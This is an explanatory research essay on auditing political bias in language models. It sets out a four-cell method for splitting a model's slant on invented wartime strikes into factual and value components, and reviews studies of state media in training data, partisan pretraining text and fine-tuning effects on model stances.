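*v*₁(*b*₁) − *v*₂(*b*₂) = [*v*₁(*b*₁) − *v*₁(*b*₂)] + [*v*₁(*b*₂) − *v*₂(*b*₂)]

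*v*₁(*b*₁) − *v*₂(*b*₂) = [*v*₂(*b*₁) − *v*₂(*b*₂)] + [*v*₁(*b*₁) − *v*₂(*b*₁)]

In each line, the left bracket is the part due to facts and the right bracket is the part due to values. In another invented case, an earlier checkpoint gives a toll of 40 and adds 0.15 points per death, while a later one gives a toll of 20 and adds 0.10 points per death.

| | Earlier account (40 deaths) | Later account (20 deaths) |
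|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint's rating | 7 | 4 |
| Later checkpoint's rating | 5 | 3 |

The rating fell from 7 to 3 between the checkpoints. Facts account for 3 of the 4 points if the evaluator swaps the accounts first, and for 2 if she swaps the standards first. So the factual share is between half and three quarters, and a report that gave only one figure would be misleading.

Both accounts should use fictional names, as in any test for a level shift. They should also avoid terms that mix fact and judgment, such as "massacre", because these would pass one checkpoint's judgment to the other along with the facts.

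The most similar published study to this design is about the quality of chatbot answers. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 models choose the better response in 50,013 pairs and compare the responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity and detail. When two models chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons, so much of their disagreement seems to come from how they weigh the attributes. But in those cases they agreed on factual accuracy only about 64% of the time.

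Cao and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicted each model's choices from its attribute judgements, and then swapped parts of it. The formula predicted 82.2% of choices with a model's own parts, 73.9% with substituted attribute judgements and 79.9% with another model's weights. Cao and colleagues warn that the larger drop from substituting judgements doesn't show that perception matters more than priorities, because the two swaps were not of comparable size. The account swap avoids part of this problem, since its components are actual ratings that add up to the whole difference. Its result still depends on how far apart those two accounts are, and is weak evidence about other models or events.

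### Oaxaca-Blinder and mediation analysis

Economists have split gaps like this since 1973, when Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published what became the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition. It divides a wage gap between two groups into a part due to different characteristics, such as work experience, and a part due to different pay for the same characteristics. In a model's account of an event, the facts correspond to the characteristics, and the standard the model applies to them corresponds to the pay rates.

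Jann, in *The Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition for linear regression models* (2008), gives a version with three terms, one of them for the interaction. Write *d* for the toll in the model's account and *w* for its weight per death. For the invented model in the four cells, the gap is then

*w*ₐ(*d*ᵦ − *d*ₐ) + *d*ₐ(*w*ᵦ − *w*ₐ) + (*d*ᵦ − *d*ₐ)(*w*ᵦ − *w*ₐ) = 1.8 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 3.0,

where the subscripts stand for sides A and B. Facts explain 1.8 points if the interaction goes to values and 2.4 if it goes to facts. The four cells gave 1.8 to 2.0 because they compare each side with a fictional country, whose weight of 0.10 lies between the other two. The evaluator can find the wider range with one more prompt, in which B's strike kills 20 people.

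The choice of reference group can change the conclusion. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) compares deaths among men and women in intensive care. Among patients with a moderately raised heart rate, men's death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher. Men's condition on admission explained 2.1 points of that gap when women were the reference group, but −0.7 points when men were. The second figure suggests that men's condition was no disadvantage, though it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Across 139 subsets of the data, switching the reference group changed the sign of at least one component of the gap in 27 subsets with linear regression and in 76 with a pretrained transformer, although few of these reversals were statistically significant.

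A reversal requires some fact to count in opposite directions for the two groups. That is unlikely for death tolls, since hardly any model will rate a strike as less wrong because it killed more people. It is easier to imagine for the order of events, since a model might excuse A's strike because it followed the other side's shelling, but treat the same timing as evidence of vengefulness in B. Quintero and colleagues recommend always reporting both directions, and they object to Shapley-style averages because averaging a positive and a negative component hides the disagreement.

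Mediation analysis, which is common in epidemiology, measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step, the mediator. Here the cause is which side dropped the bomb, the mediator is the model's account, and the outcome is the rating. The gap of 1.2 that remains when the evaluator supplies the record is a "controlled direct effect", which *Extracting Mechanisms from Heterogeneous Effects* (2024) defines as the effect when the researcher fixes the mediator at a chosen value. There are again two versions of the effect that passes through the mediator, and *Efficient nonparametric estimation of causal mediation effects* (2016) calls them the pure and the total indirect effect. *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (2017) shows that its causal effects can take the form of Oaxaca-Blinder decompositions, so the two methods also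 overlap mathematically.

Both methods assume that the researcher has included every characteristic that matters, an assumption that *A New Causal Decomposition Paradigm towards Health Equity* (2022) calls problematic. Someone evaluating a model can put any account into any prompt, whereas an economist can't give one worker another's experience. But the evaluator still has to assume that the account covers all the facts that affect the verdict, and that a fact in the prompt has the same effect as one the model learned in training.

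### Published tests that come close

No published evaluation seems to have given a model corrected facts about political events and then measured its judgement again. Several studies have done part of this. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) asked models separate factual and disputable questions about East Asian politics, and noted that researchers had rarely drawn this distinction systematically. Salnikov and colleagues described each event in the prompt, but did not compare the answers with those the model gave based on its own account of the event.

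In *MillStone*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) asked models neutral questions on 107 contentious issues in the United States, first with nothing else in the prompt and then with human-written arguments for one or both sides. The models changed their stance on many issues. Some resisted, and one-sided arguments against a TikTok ban moved Llama 3.1 8B 12.2% towards supporting the ban. But the arguments mix facts with value judgements, so either could have caused a change of stance. Replacing the arguments with a plain record of events would make the experiment half of the four-cell design.

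### Faults that spoil the split

A model's ratings may not fully reflect the record it is given. Suppose the invented model treats A's strike as if it had killed 30 people, midway between the model's own toll and the record's. It then rates the strike 3.7. The gap measured with the record and real names is 2.1 instead of 1.2, so 0.9 points of factual skew look like a double standard.

Models resist supplied facts to very different degrees. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) had models grade answers against a reference answer, then swapped in a reference that conflicted with what they had learned in training. Grading accuracy fell by as much as 59.8 points for one model, but never by more than 2.8 for another. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), a survey, reports seemingly contradictory findings on whether models follow the prompt or their memory. In one study it covers, models readily accepted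 a coherent text when it was the only evidence, but favoured their memory when the prompt contained evidence both for and against that memory. A record that mentions the rival toll may therefore correct the model less than one that doesn't. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) cites work in which a model's choice between prompt and memory also depended on how prominent the subject was in its training data. If A is a famous country and B an obscure one, the record may therefore correct the model's account of one side more than the other.

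To check whether a model disbelieves the toll it was given, an evaluator can ask it after its verdict what toll it relied on, and count how often it rejects the premise for each side. Raising the toll and watching the rating won't reveal disbelief, because a double standard also makes the rating change less. The evaluator can also add the record's sources to the prompt. If the gap between the sides then narrows, disbelief was inflating the share of the slant attributed to values.

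A model may also take the record as a hint that the user wants equal treatment, and even out its ratings whatever the record contains. The whole gap would then seem to come from facts. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that replacing contested terms in a question without changing its substance reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of matched pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones.

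Two extra prompts can test whether the facts in the record are what narrows the gap between the ratings. The first adds a text of the same length and tone about the two towns that doesn't mention the strikes. If this text narrows the gap as much as the record does, the facts weren't responsible. The second adds a deliberately false record in which A's strike killed 80 people. A model that uses the numbers should now condemn A more, and the invented model would rate A's strike 8.2 and B's 5.8. If a model gives the two strikes equal ratings again, it is balancing the ratings rather than using the numbers.

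The record includes only some of the facts, and any factual assumption it leaves open is counted in the values share, including beliefs about causes, such as whether the strike shortened the war. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which analyses three debates about the risks of AI, found that speakers differed more over what would happen and how the world works than over specific facts, and that values were never the largest source of conflict. Whether this holds for arguments about wars is unknown, but a record that lists only events would not settle such differences. The evaluator should therefore have someone else write a longer record from other sources, including the likely causes and consequences, and run the cells again. If the values share falls from 1.2 to 0.5, at least some of the original share was factual.

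Facts and values are harder to separate if the model's values influence which facts it brings up. If a model omits A's strikes because training rewarded answers that were kind to A, the design counts the omission as factual, though a preference caused it. That label is useful for judging whether supplying the facts would help, but it misidentifies where the slant came from. The evaluator can look for this by building the model's own account twice, once from open questions and once from direct ones. If the gap shrinks when she supplies the account based on direct questions, the model had the facts and left them out. She can also check whether the account changes when the model gives its verdict first.

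There is little evidence on this question. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated four studies of people who reason towards conclusions they already favour, and found that models without an assigned persona did not appear to behave as people did. This is mildly reassuring, but the studies tested how models use information in a prompt, not what they recall. What a model treats as true can also affect what it writes. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, found that Llama 3.1 sometimes refused to write documents supporting claims it treated as false.

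The split also depends on the rating scale. Even when the ratings are well below the ceiling of 10, the interaction can result from the choice of scale. If the evaluator subtracts the base of 1 from each rating in the four-cell table and takes logarithms, the gaps become 0.98, 0.29, 0.69 and 0. The interaction disappears, and facts account for 71% of the slant in either order, compared with 60% to 67% on the original scale. Neither scale is the correct one, so she should repeat the calculation on a second scale, such as the number of deaths at which a verdict changes, and distrust any conclusion that holds on only one.

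Refusals can distort the split between facts and values if the model refuses more often about one side. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, asked three small models about Americans and North Koreans with mental health conditions, in situations such as renting out a room. Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans, while the other two models never refused. Dropping the refusals, as many audits do, hides this difference. Scoring them is worse, because a polite refusal contains no biased language. When the researchers included refusals, the North Korean score on a dictionary of biased words fell from 2.16 to 1.95 times the American score, which made the bias against North Koreans look smaller even though Llama refused more prompts about them.

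In the four-cell design, the record can change how often a model refuses. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) reports that Gemini refused 98% of brief German-language questions about Swiss referendums but only 13% when the prompt gave full context. Triedman and Shmatikov found that even balanced arguments sharply reduced refusals by Claude models. An evaluator who averages whatever answers she gets may therefore be comparing different events in different cells. She should calculate the split only from pairs that the model rated in all four cells, and report refusals by side and by cell. To test how much the missing answers could matter, she can fill them with 1s for A and 10s for B, then the reverse. If the values share stays above zero both times, refusals can't explain it.

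### Putting an interval on the split

The events are a sample, so a different set of strikes would give a different split. Giesecke and Jann make the same point about wages in *Decomposition methods*, where they explain that formulas that treat the workers' characteristics as fixed miss an important source of uncertainty.

The bootstrap is a simple remedy. It estimates the uncertainty by drawing new samples from the original one. With 50 pairs of events, the evaluator draws 50 at random, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. For each pair drawn, she includes all its ratings from all four cells, including repeated runs. She then computes the four average gaps, the split in both orders, and the interaction. She repeats this procedure 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results for each quantity is its interval.

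Resampling individual answers would make the interval far too narrow, because answers about the same strike aren't independent. Abboud and colleagues resampled whole scenario templates for this reason, and checked that their findings held when they resampled country pairs. If several strikes belong to one campaign, the evaluator should resample whole campaigns.

As a rough guide, suppose the values share averages 1.2 points across pairs, with a standard deviation of 2. With 25 pairs, the standard error is 2/√25 = 0.4, and the interval runs from about 0.4 to 2.0. That is enough to show a double standard, but not to measure it precisely. The shares should be reported in points before percentages, because percentages become meaningless as the total gap approaches zero. For example, a model with a factual skew of 1.5 points against B and a double standard of 1.5 points against A has no overall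 gap.

### What to report

A reader needs enough to redo the split and to see where it might fail:

- the average rating for each side in all four cells, with the number of pairs
- both orders of the split, the interaction and their intervals
- the reference record, the model's own accounts and the exact prompts
- refusals and premise rejections, by side and by cell
- the results with the irrelevant text, the false record, the longer record and the second scale
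- the model version, the date, the language and whether search was on

Many of these results support a narrower claim than "the model is biased".

| Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| The record narrows the gap and the irrelevant text doesn't | Factual skew causes part of the slant |
| A gap remains with the record and real names, survives the longer record, and has an interval that excludes zero | The model has a double standard |
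| Given the same account with fictional names, one model rates both sides lower than another does, but rates unrelated misdeeds the same | There is a level shift between the two models |
| The irrelevant text narrows the gap as much as the record does | The model responds to the prompt's form, and the split is unreliable |
| A gap remains, but the model often rejects the record for one side only | Disbelief or a double standard could explain the gap |
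| The factual share changes sign with the order | The four cells stand, but no single split does |

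## What training data and deployed models show about coverage and attitudes

Separating factual skew from value skew tells developers which fault a model has, but not what caused it. One possible cause is selective coverage, in which each report is true but the choice of events is one-sided. Such coverage can leave a model with a lopsided account of a war. It is harder to tell whether it also makes the model judge one side more harshly, even when the prompt includes the full record.

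Researchers have compared the text that models learn from with the answers the models give, and the two usually lean the same way. But most of the scores used to measure this lean combine facts, judgements and tone, and most of the text combines selective coverage with evaluative commentary on the events. This makes it hard to tell what the models learned and which feature of the text they learned it from.

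### State-controlled media and answers in 37 countries

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* that governments influence language models by controlling the media whose text the models learn from. The paper appeared in *Nature* in May and combines six studies.

The broadest of them covers 37 countries. In each, at least 70% of the world's speakers of the national language live in the country, so most text in Turkmen, for example, probably comes from Turkmenistan. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two Claude 3 models politically sensitive questions about each country's leaders and institutions, once in English and once in the national language. There were about 135 questions per country, according to *Cross-National Audit*, a page on the study's companion website. The researchers translated the answers, and a language model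 chose the one that "reflects more positively" on the subject. GPT-4o judged the GPT models and Claude Opus judged the Claude models, so each judge also assessed its own answers. The less free a country's press, the more often the judge chose the answer in the national language. For countries with the freest media, the language made little difference, or the English answer was slightly more favourable.

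Comparing two answers about the same country holds the government's actual record constant. But UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web* stresses that the result is still a correlation. English-language text is probably more critical of Turkmenistan's government than of Norway's, and that alone would widen the gap for Turkmenistan. Languages such as Turkmen also have little text online. If models give vaguer answers in those languages, a judge may read the vagueness as favourable.

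To look for a mechanism, the researchers searched CulturaX, an open collection of web text, for documents that shared many five-word sequences with Chinese state-scripted news or with articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, a Communist Party app. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language part. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, also on the companion site, reports that this is about 41 times the share that comes from Chinese Wikipedia. The match rate reached 24% for documents containing keywords about party plenums. UC San Diego reports that only about 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news websites. A developer who blocked those sites would therefore still collect most of this text.

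Developers of commercial models don't publish their training data, so CulturaX is only a stand-in for it. The researchers therefore tested whether commercial models had memorised phrases from state media. They gave the models the first half of 1,000 distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media and 1,000 from general Chinese web text, then compared each continuation with the original ending. The models completed 3% to 10% of the state phrases, which matched or exceeded their rate for the general ones. This is good evidence that the models' training data contained the state phrases, probably many times over. But a model can complete a phrase without answering questions in line with it.

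The newer models completed more phrases. *Memorization Evidence* lists changes to the test that may explain some of the increase. The researchers told the newer models to continue the text without comment and allowed them up to 256 tokens (short pieces of text) instead of 64. The revised scoring looks for a match anywhere in the continuation, so longer answers have more chances to match.

*How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* is the only one of the six studies that changed a model's training. The researchers continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from 2023, on scripted state news, other state-controlled news, or general Chinese web text, then asked it questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and politics. After training on 6,400 documents of scripted news, the model gave an answer more favourable to the government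 than the original model's in about 80% of comparisons. All three kinds of text raised the share above one half, but scripted news raised it most and general web text least. The effect also spread to other languages, most strongly to those with writing systems similar to Chinese, such as Japanese.

The 80% figure measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* also warns that recently added documents influence a model more than older ones do, so the same documents scattered through the original training run might have had a much smaller effect. Still, because the researchers chose what the model trained on, the result is the paper's best evidence that state media can cause a change in answers.

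The remaining two studies compared commercial models' answers in Chinese and English. Nine annotators compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 without knowing which language each prompt had used. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the Chinese government in 75.3% of comparisons on questions about China, but about as often as chance would predict on other questions. The researchers found the same tendency in other models and with questions from real users.

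### What "favourable to the government" measures

A judge who picks the more positive of two answers does not have to say why, so the score is the same whether the answers differ in facts, judgement or wording. Suppose a model describes a government's crackdown on a protest in two languages. One answer could be rated more positive because it leaves out the deaths, which is a factual difference. It could also be rated more positive because it gives the full death toll but calls the crackdown necessary, which is a difference in judgement, or because it gives the same facts in gentler wording, with no verdict.

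Annotators didn't pick GPT-3.5's Chinese answers more often on questions that weren't about China, as they should have if the model were just more polite in Chinese. The difference between the languages therefore concerns China in particular, but it could be in the facts, the verdicts or the wording.

Good Authority prints an example from the further-training experiment. Asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, with power concentrated in the central government. After training on state-coordinated documents, the model answered that China is a democratic country whose socialist system "fully reflects people's democracy". "Autocracy" is a mixed term, and at least three changes could have produced the new answer. The model may have changed its account of who holds power, changed its test for calling a country democratic, or started to write in the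 voice of the documents. An evaluator could learn more by asking who appoints the head of government and whether opposition parties may compete, then describing the same institutions in an invented country and asking whether it is a democracy.

The authors have repeated the audits on newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. According to *Model Audit*, which describes 828 questions about six countries, all nine models in the Chinese-English comparison were still more favourable to China in Chinese than in English. In the rerun of the international audit, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers in the national language was −0.89. The pattern measured in the paper's now-obsolete models therefore persists in newer ones.

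The newer figures treat refusals differently from the original audits, which sent them to the judge, where a refusal usually loses to a real answer. The reruns dropped any question that a model refused in either language. This removed many more questions for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which refused 33.6% of the international set, than for GPT-5.5, which refused 2.5%. The score also measures a difference between languages, much as a name swap measures a difference between countries. DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answers won only 59% of comparisons about China, a small gap, because its English answers were already strongly favourable and called China's legal system "fundamentally fair and just". In a separate comparison of the models within each language, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both.

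The six studies are persuasive evidence that state media affect how models write about governments, but much weaker evidence about values, because none of them scored facts and judgements separately.

### What state outlets publish and leave out

For *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million state media articles in 114 languages from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two large collections of web text for training language models. They counted independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media, along with outlets under government control.

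In English, state media made up only 0.2% to 0.6% of pages in each crawl. The share of those pages that came from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Much of the rise reflects a loss of independent text rather than a large increase in propaganda. The sharpest rise began in late 2024, as independent publishers blocked web crawlers and their page counts fell several-fold, while those of controlled outlets changed far less. The researchers applied the 2025 labels to every year, although an outlet's independence can change. With the 2022 labels, the share rises from 33% to 82%.

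State media supply a larger share of pages in languages with little text online. They supplied 17.8% of pages in Uyghur, 8.3% in Turkmen and 7.8% in Belarusian. But a high share doesn't always mean government control. State media made up 7.7% of the text in Norwegian Nynorsk, and none of those pages came from controlled outlets, compared with about 59% of the state-media pages in Uyghur.

For Chinese, the share was 0.2%, far below the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found in CulturaX, probably because Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own websites, while Waight and colleagues looked for matching phrases anywhere. If only 12% of the matches came from government or news websites, those matches made up about 0.2% of the Chinese text. The two collections are different, so the close agreement may be partly luck, but it suggests that counting by website misses most of the state's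 text in Chinese.

The part of the work most relevant to selective coverage compares controlled Russian and Ukrainian media on Crimea. The researchers used a language model to extract factual statements from articles and grouped the statements by topic. Each country's collection in its own language held about 430,000 statements, so differences in coverage are fairly easy to interpret.

| Crimean topic | Share of statements from Russian media | Share from Ukrainian media |
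|---|---|---|
| The Kerch Strait Bridge, which links Crimea to Russia | 96.0% | 4.0% |
| The 2014 referendum | 64.6% | 35.4% |
| The 2018 naval incident in the Kerch Strait | 52.0% | 48.0% |
| The dispute over water from the North Crimean Canal | 35.3% | 64.7% |
| The Mejlis, the representative body of the Crimean Tatars | 31.9% | 68.1% |

The outlets also described the same events differently. In English, a Russian statement described the peninsula as having "rejoined Russia", while a Ukrainian one described Russia as annexing it. Russian and Ukrainian media therefore differ in both the topics they cover and the language they use. If a model trained mostly on one country's media ended up with that country's attitudes, an observer could not tell which difference was responsible.

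Li and colleagues used retrieval, which finds documents and places them in the prompt, to test how state media influences models' answers. They asked four models, in English and in the claimants' languages, which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. When the prompt included state media articles from the country whose language the question was in, the answers shifted towards that country's claims. The effect was largest when the articles were in English, the language states use to address foreign readers.

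Compared with using no documents, retrieving state media lowered the models' agreement with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 settings, raised it in 2 and left it about the same in 6. Retrieving Wikipedia articles raised agreement in 7 of 8 settings, which is unsurprising because Wikipedia also supplied the reference answers. Articles from all the claimants together made the answers more consistent across languages than articles from one side did, but they also lowered agreement with Wikipedia more.

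The retrieval test scores which country a model names, so it is closer to a test of facts than of attitudes. But "belongs to" can mean legal title or actual control, and these differ for Crimea. The experiment also doesn't change a model's parameters, so it can't show what effect the same articles would have in training. All four models are now old (GPT-4o was the strongest), and the researchers plan to repeat the test on newer ones.

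### Left-leaning text and left-leaning models

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025, revised 2026), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues looked for a link between text and attitudes on the ordinary left-right divide rather than on governments and wars. They chose OLMo 3 7B, Falcon 2 11B and Pythia 12B, three open models whose training data is public and doesn't overlap. They drew between about 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each dataset, and two language models labelled every document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

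To compare the data with the models, they scored both on eight policy issues. Another language model decided whether each document supported or opposed a policy, such as a larger welfare state or tighter limits on migration. The score for a dataset is

(*S* − *O*) / (*S* + *O*),

where *S* is the number of supporting documents and *O* the number of opposing ones. For the models, the researchers used 239 statements from European voting-advice websites and collected 2,160 answers to each, across many wordings. The table gives the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents, and the correlation between the scores of each dataset and those of the model at that stage of training.

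| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one | Correlation with the model (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 1.77 | 0.92 (0.62 to 0.99) |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, end of pretraining | 1.66 | 0.91 (0.59 to 0.98) |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 2.27 | 0.88 (0.46 to 0.98) |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 2.55 | 0.66 (−0.09 to 0.93) |
| Dolci SFT | OLMo 3, fine-tuning on example answers | 6.28 | 0.96 (0.80 to 0.99) |
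| Dolci DPO | OLMo 3, training on preferred answers | 4.46 | 0.93 (0.67 to 0.99) |

Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. The true ratios may be higher, because the labelling method identified 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones in a test on news articles. The average correlation was 0.88, counting the final version of OLMo 3 as a seventh case.

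That figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Each correlation is based on only eight issues, so the intervals are wide, and five of the seven cases are versions of one model. The datasets also correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so Falcon's answers might match OLMo's data about as well as they match Falcon's own.

A general lean could produce most of the correlation by itself. Roughly half of the eight issues name left-wing policies and half name right-wing ones. Suppose a dataset and a model both score around +0.5 on four left-wing policies and −0.5 on four right-wing ones, with unrelated scatter of 0.2 around those averages. The expected correlation is then about 0.86, even though support in the data doesn't predict the model's support among policies on the same side.

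Neither measure isolates coverage, because a single left or right label combines the events or issues a document covers, the words it uses and the policy it favours. Ceron and colleagues found that left-leaning documents more often dealt with minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing, while right-leaning ones focused more on taxation, Christianity and gun laws. A report on evictions might therefore count as left-leaning because of its topic, its wording or the remedy it proposes.

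The eight-issue score does not measure the amount of coverage. A dataset with 30 supporting and 10 opposing documents on migration gets 0.5, and so does one with 30,000 and 10,000. The 0.88 correlation is therefore between positions in the text and positions in the model's answers, which is closer to a test of commentary than of coverage. The answers also mix facts and values, because a model may support free childcare because of a prediction about its effects. Ceron and colleagues call the relationship associative rather than causal.

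### What post-training does to earlier attitudes

Users rarely meet a base model, so an attitude from pretraining matters to them only if it survives post-training. It seems to survive in OLMo 3. Ceron and colleagues found that the model's positions leaned the same way at every stage, and that their correlation with the data rose only from 0.91 at the end of pretraining to 0.96 after fine-tuning. They conclude that the match existed before post-training. But the post-training data leaned the same way as the pretraining data, and more strongly, so we can't tell from OLMo 3 what happens when the two conflict. Some of the increase may also come from the test format, because base models answer such questions inconsistently.

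Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, reports what looks like the opposite result for Llama 3.1 8B. She gave the base model and its post-trained version 84 openings to complete. The base model continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", while the post-trained version described the proposal neutrally. On abortion, the base model produced an argument that access should be a right, while the post-trained version listed arguments for and against. The post-trained version gave balanced answers to all the political prompts.

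Tam also examined the two models' internal activity using a probe, a simple classifier that takes this activity as input. She had earlier trained it on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to separate Republican from Democratic text. On her 84 openings, the probe's scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25 in the base model but only from −0.01 to 0.39 after post-training. In her earlier work, pushing the post-trained model's activity along the probe's direction could still produce partisan text, though sometimes for the wrong party. She concludes that post-training disconnected the partisan structure from the output without removing it.

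The probe scores deserve less weight than the completions. Tam trained the probe on the post-trained model, and she warns that its scores for the base model don't have a clear partisan meaning. Part of the narrowing could therefore come from using the probe on a model it wasn't trained on.

Tam and Ceron and colleagues probably disagree because they asked questions in different forms. Ceron and colleagues made the model take a position, while Tam let it list several. Tam suggests that the left lean in many earlier studies may be an artefact of forced choices. That may be true of some of them, but a user who asks which of two policies is better also forces a choice, so the lean can still reach users. A balanced answer can also have a factual skew if it leaves out events that one side's arguments rest on.

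The same base model continued "The Heritage Foundation promotes" in the voice of that conservative think tank and "The ACLU fights for" in the voice of a civil liberties group on the other side of many disputes. These completions look more like source inference than a pretrained attitude. In source inference, a model infers from a text what kind of author wrote it and continues as that author would. Further training on one government's news might likewise make that government's voice the default without changing any standard the model applies across voices.

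Post-training can also reverse an attitude if it includes enough opposing examples. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) first trained Llama 3.1 8B to give Democratic or Republican answers to survey questions. A second round of fine-tuning on a roughly even mix of answers brought the model back to the middle, however partisan it had been. An even mix left the earlier preference almost intact when the method instead trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Whether the earlier preference survives thus depends on the method as well as the data, although the model learned these preferences from explicit answers to opinion questions, not from coverage of events.

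All of this evidence about training stages comes from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and Meta used no reinforcement learning in its post-training, while current assistants usually go through a lot of it. Audits of newer commercial models show that a difference between Chinese and English answers remains after full post-training, but they can't show at which stage of training it arose. Pretraining text differs between the two languages, and developers may also post-train their models more thoroughly in English. Either could leave the Chinese answers more favourable to Beijing.

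## What fine-tuning experiments show

To find out which feature of a collection of text shaped a model's stances, researchers can train copies of one model on different texts and compare the answers. Correlations between the text and the model's stances can't show this. Most researchers use fine-tuning for these experiments because a few hundred examples can change a model's answers, while pretraining takes billions of words.

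### Three routes from coverage to judgement

Suppose developers fine-tune a model on a thousand accurate reports about the invented war, nearly all of them about side B's strikes. Afterwards, the model condemns B's conduct more harshly. This could have happened in three ways.

The model's beliefs (*b*) may have changed while its values (*v*) stayed the same. It would then judge B more harshly by its old standard because it now believes B carried out more strikes.

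The model may instead have learned from commentary in the reports. If the reports use "barbaric" for B's strikes and "regrettable" for A's, the model may learn to apply a stricter standard to B, which is a change in *v*.

The cause may instead be source inference, where the model now answers as an author who sympathises with A would. This can happen even if the reports contain no loaded words, because the choice of events is a clue to who wrote them.

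The routes make different predictions.

| Route | B's verdict when the prompt supplies the full record | Topics absent from the training text |
|---|---|---|
| New beliefs, same values | Returns to its level before training | No change, unless the new facts bear on them |
| Commentary | Stays harsher | Change where the learned standard applies, such as B's conduct in another war |
| Source inference | Stays harsher | Change wherever authors of such text tend to hold distinctive views, such as on taxes or religion |

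Fine-tuning can change a model's answers by more than one route at once, and new beliefs can also spread to related topics. A model that has learned of many strikes by B may also expect B to mistreat prisoners. The most informative topics for telling factual skew from value skew are therefore those with no factual link to the training text. If reports about air strikes change a model's views on income tax, new facts about the strikes are unlikely to be the reason.

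### An early experiment with partisan text

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Feng, Park and colleagues continued the pretraining of two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of text of about the same size. News outlets and Reddit each supplied a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning collection. They filtered out potentially hateful posts, then scored the models on the Political Compass Test, which has a social and an economic scale, each running from −10 to 10.

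The models generally moved left or right to match the leaning of the text they were trained on. RoBERTa's social score changed most strikingly, from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Most of the other changes were small. On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news text moved it by 0.64.

The experiment shows that partisan text can shift a model's answers, but any of the three routes could have caused the shift, because the six collections differed in coverage, commentary and clues to the source. Reddit's larger effect could come from commentary or from clues to the source, because Reddit posts contain more opinion than news stories and also reveal more about their authors. Separating the routes would require text in which one of these features changes while the others stay the same.

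### Economics lessons that changed views on crime

In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on sets of 50 to 200 questions and answers, with each set restricted to one subject. The answers were factually defensible, with one deliberate exception.

The economics sets contain right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to the same 200 questions, all written in dry academic prose. For a question about the best tax base, the right-leaning answer stresses that taxes on capital discourage investment, the left-leaning answer stresses that capital belongs mostly to the rich, and the balanced answer weighs efficiency against fairness. Each partisan answer presents findings that suit its side, much like selective coverage. But the answers also contain commentary, because they recommend policies.

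The researchers then asked the models about subjects other than economics. GPT-4.1, acting as judge, scored each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The table shows the change in score from the original model for five of the ten categories. Negative numbers mean a move to the right.

| Subject of the questions | Right-leaning economics | Left-leaning economics | Balanced economics |
|---|---|---|---|
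| Criminal justice | −0.32 | +0.20 | −0.11 |
| Environment | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.10 |
| Health and medicine | −0.17 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| Education | −0.21 | +0.19 | −0.06 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | +0.20 | −0.02 |

All these changes are statistically distinguishable from zero. Answers about hobbies, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely moved, so the political scores don't just reflect a general effect of fine-tuning. The models also kept their skill at school mathematics.

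A model's judgments of other models' politics may be unreliable, so Graham and colleagues repeated the test without a judge. On 159 forced choices, the model trained on right-leaning economics picked the left-leaning option 23% of the time, and the one trained on left-leaning economics picked it 84% of the time. They also used 1,506 questions from American opinion surveys, scoring how much closer a model's answers were to Democrats' than to Republicans'. The original model scored +0.05, the right-leaning economics model +0.01, and the left-leaning one +0.07, which are small shifts in the expected directions.

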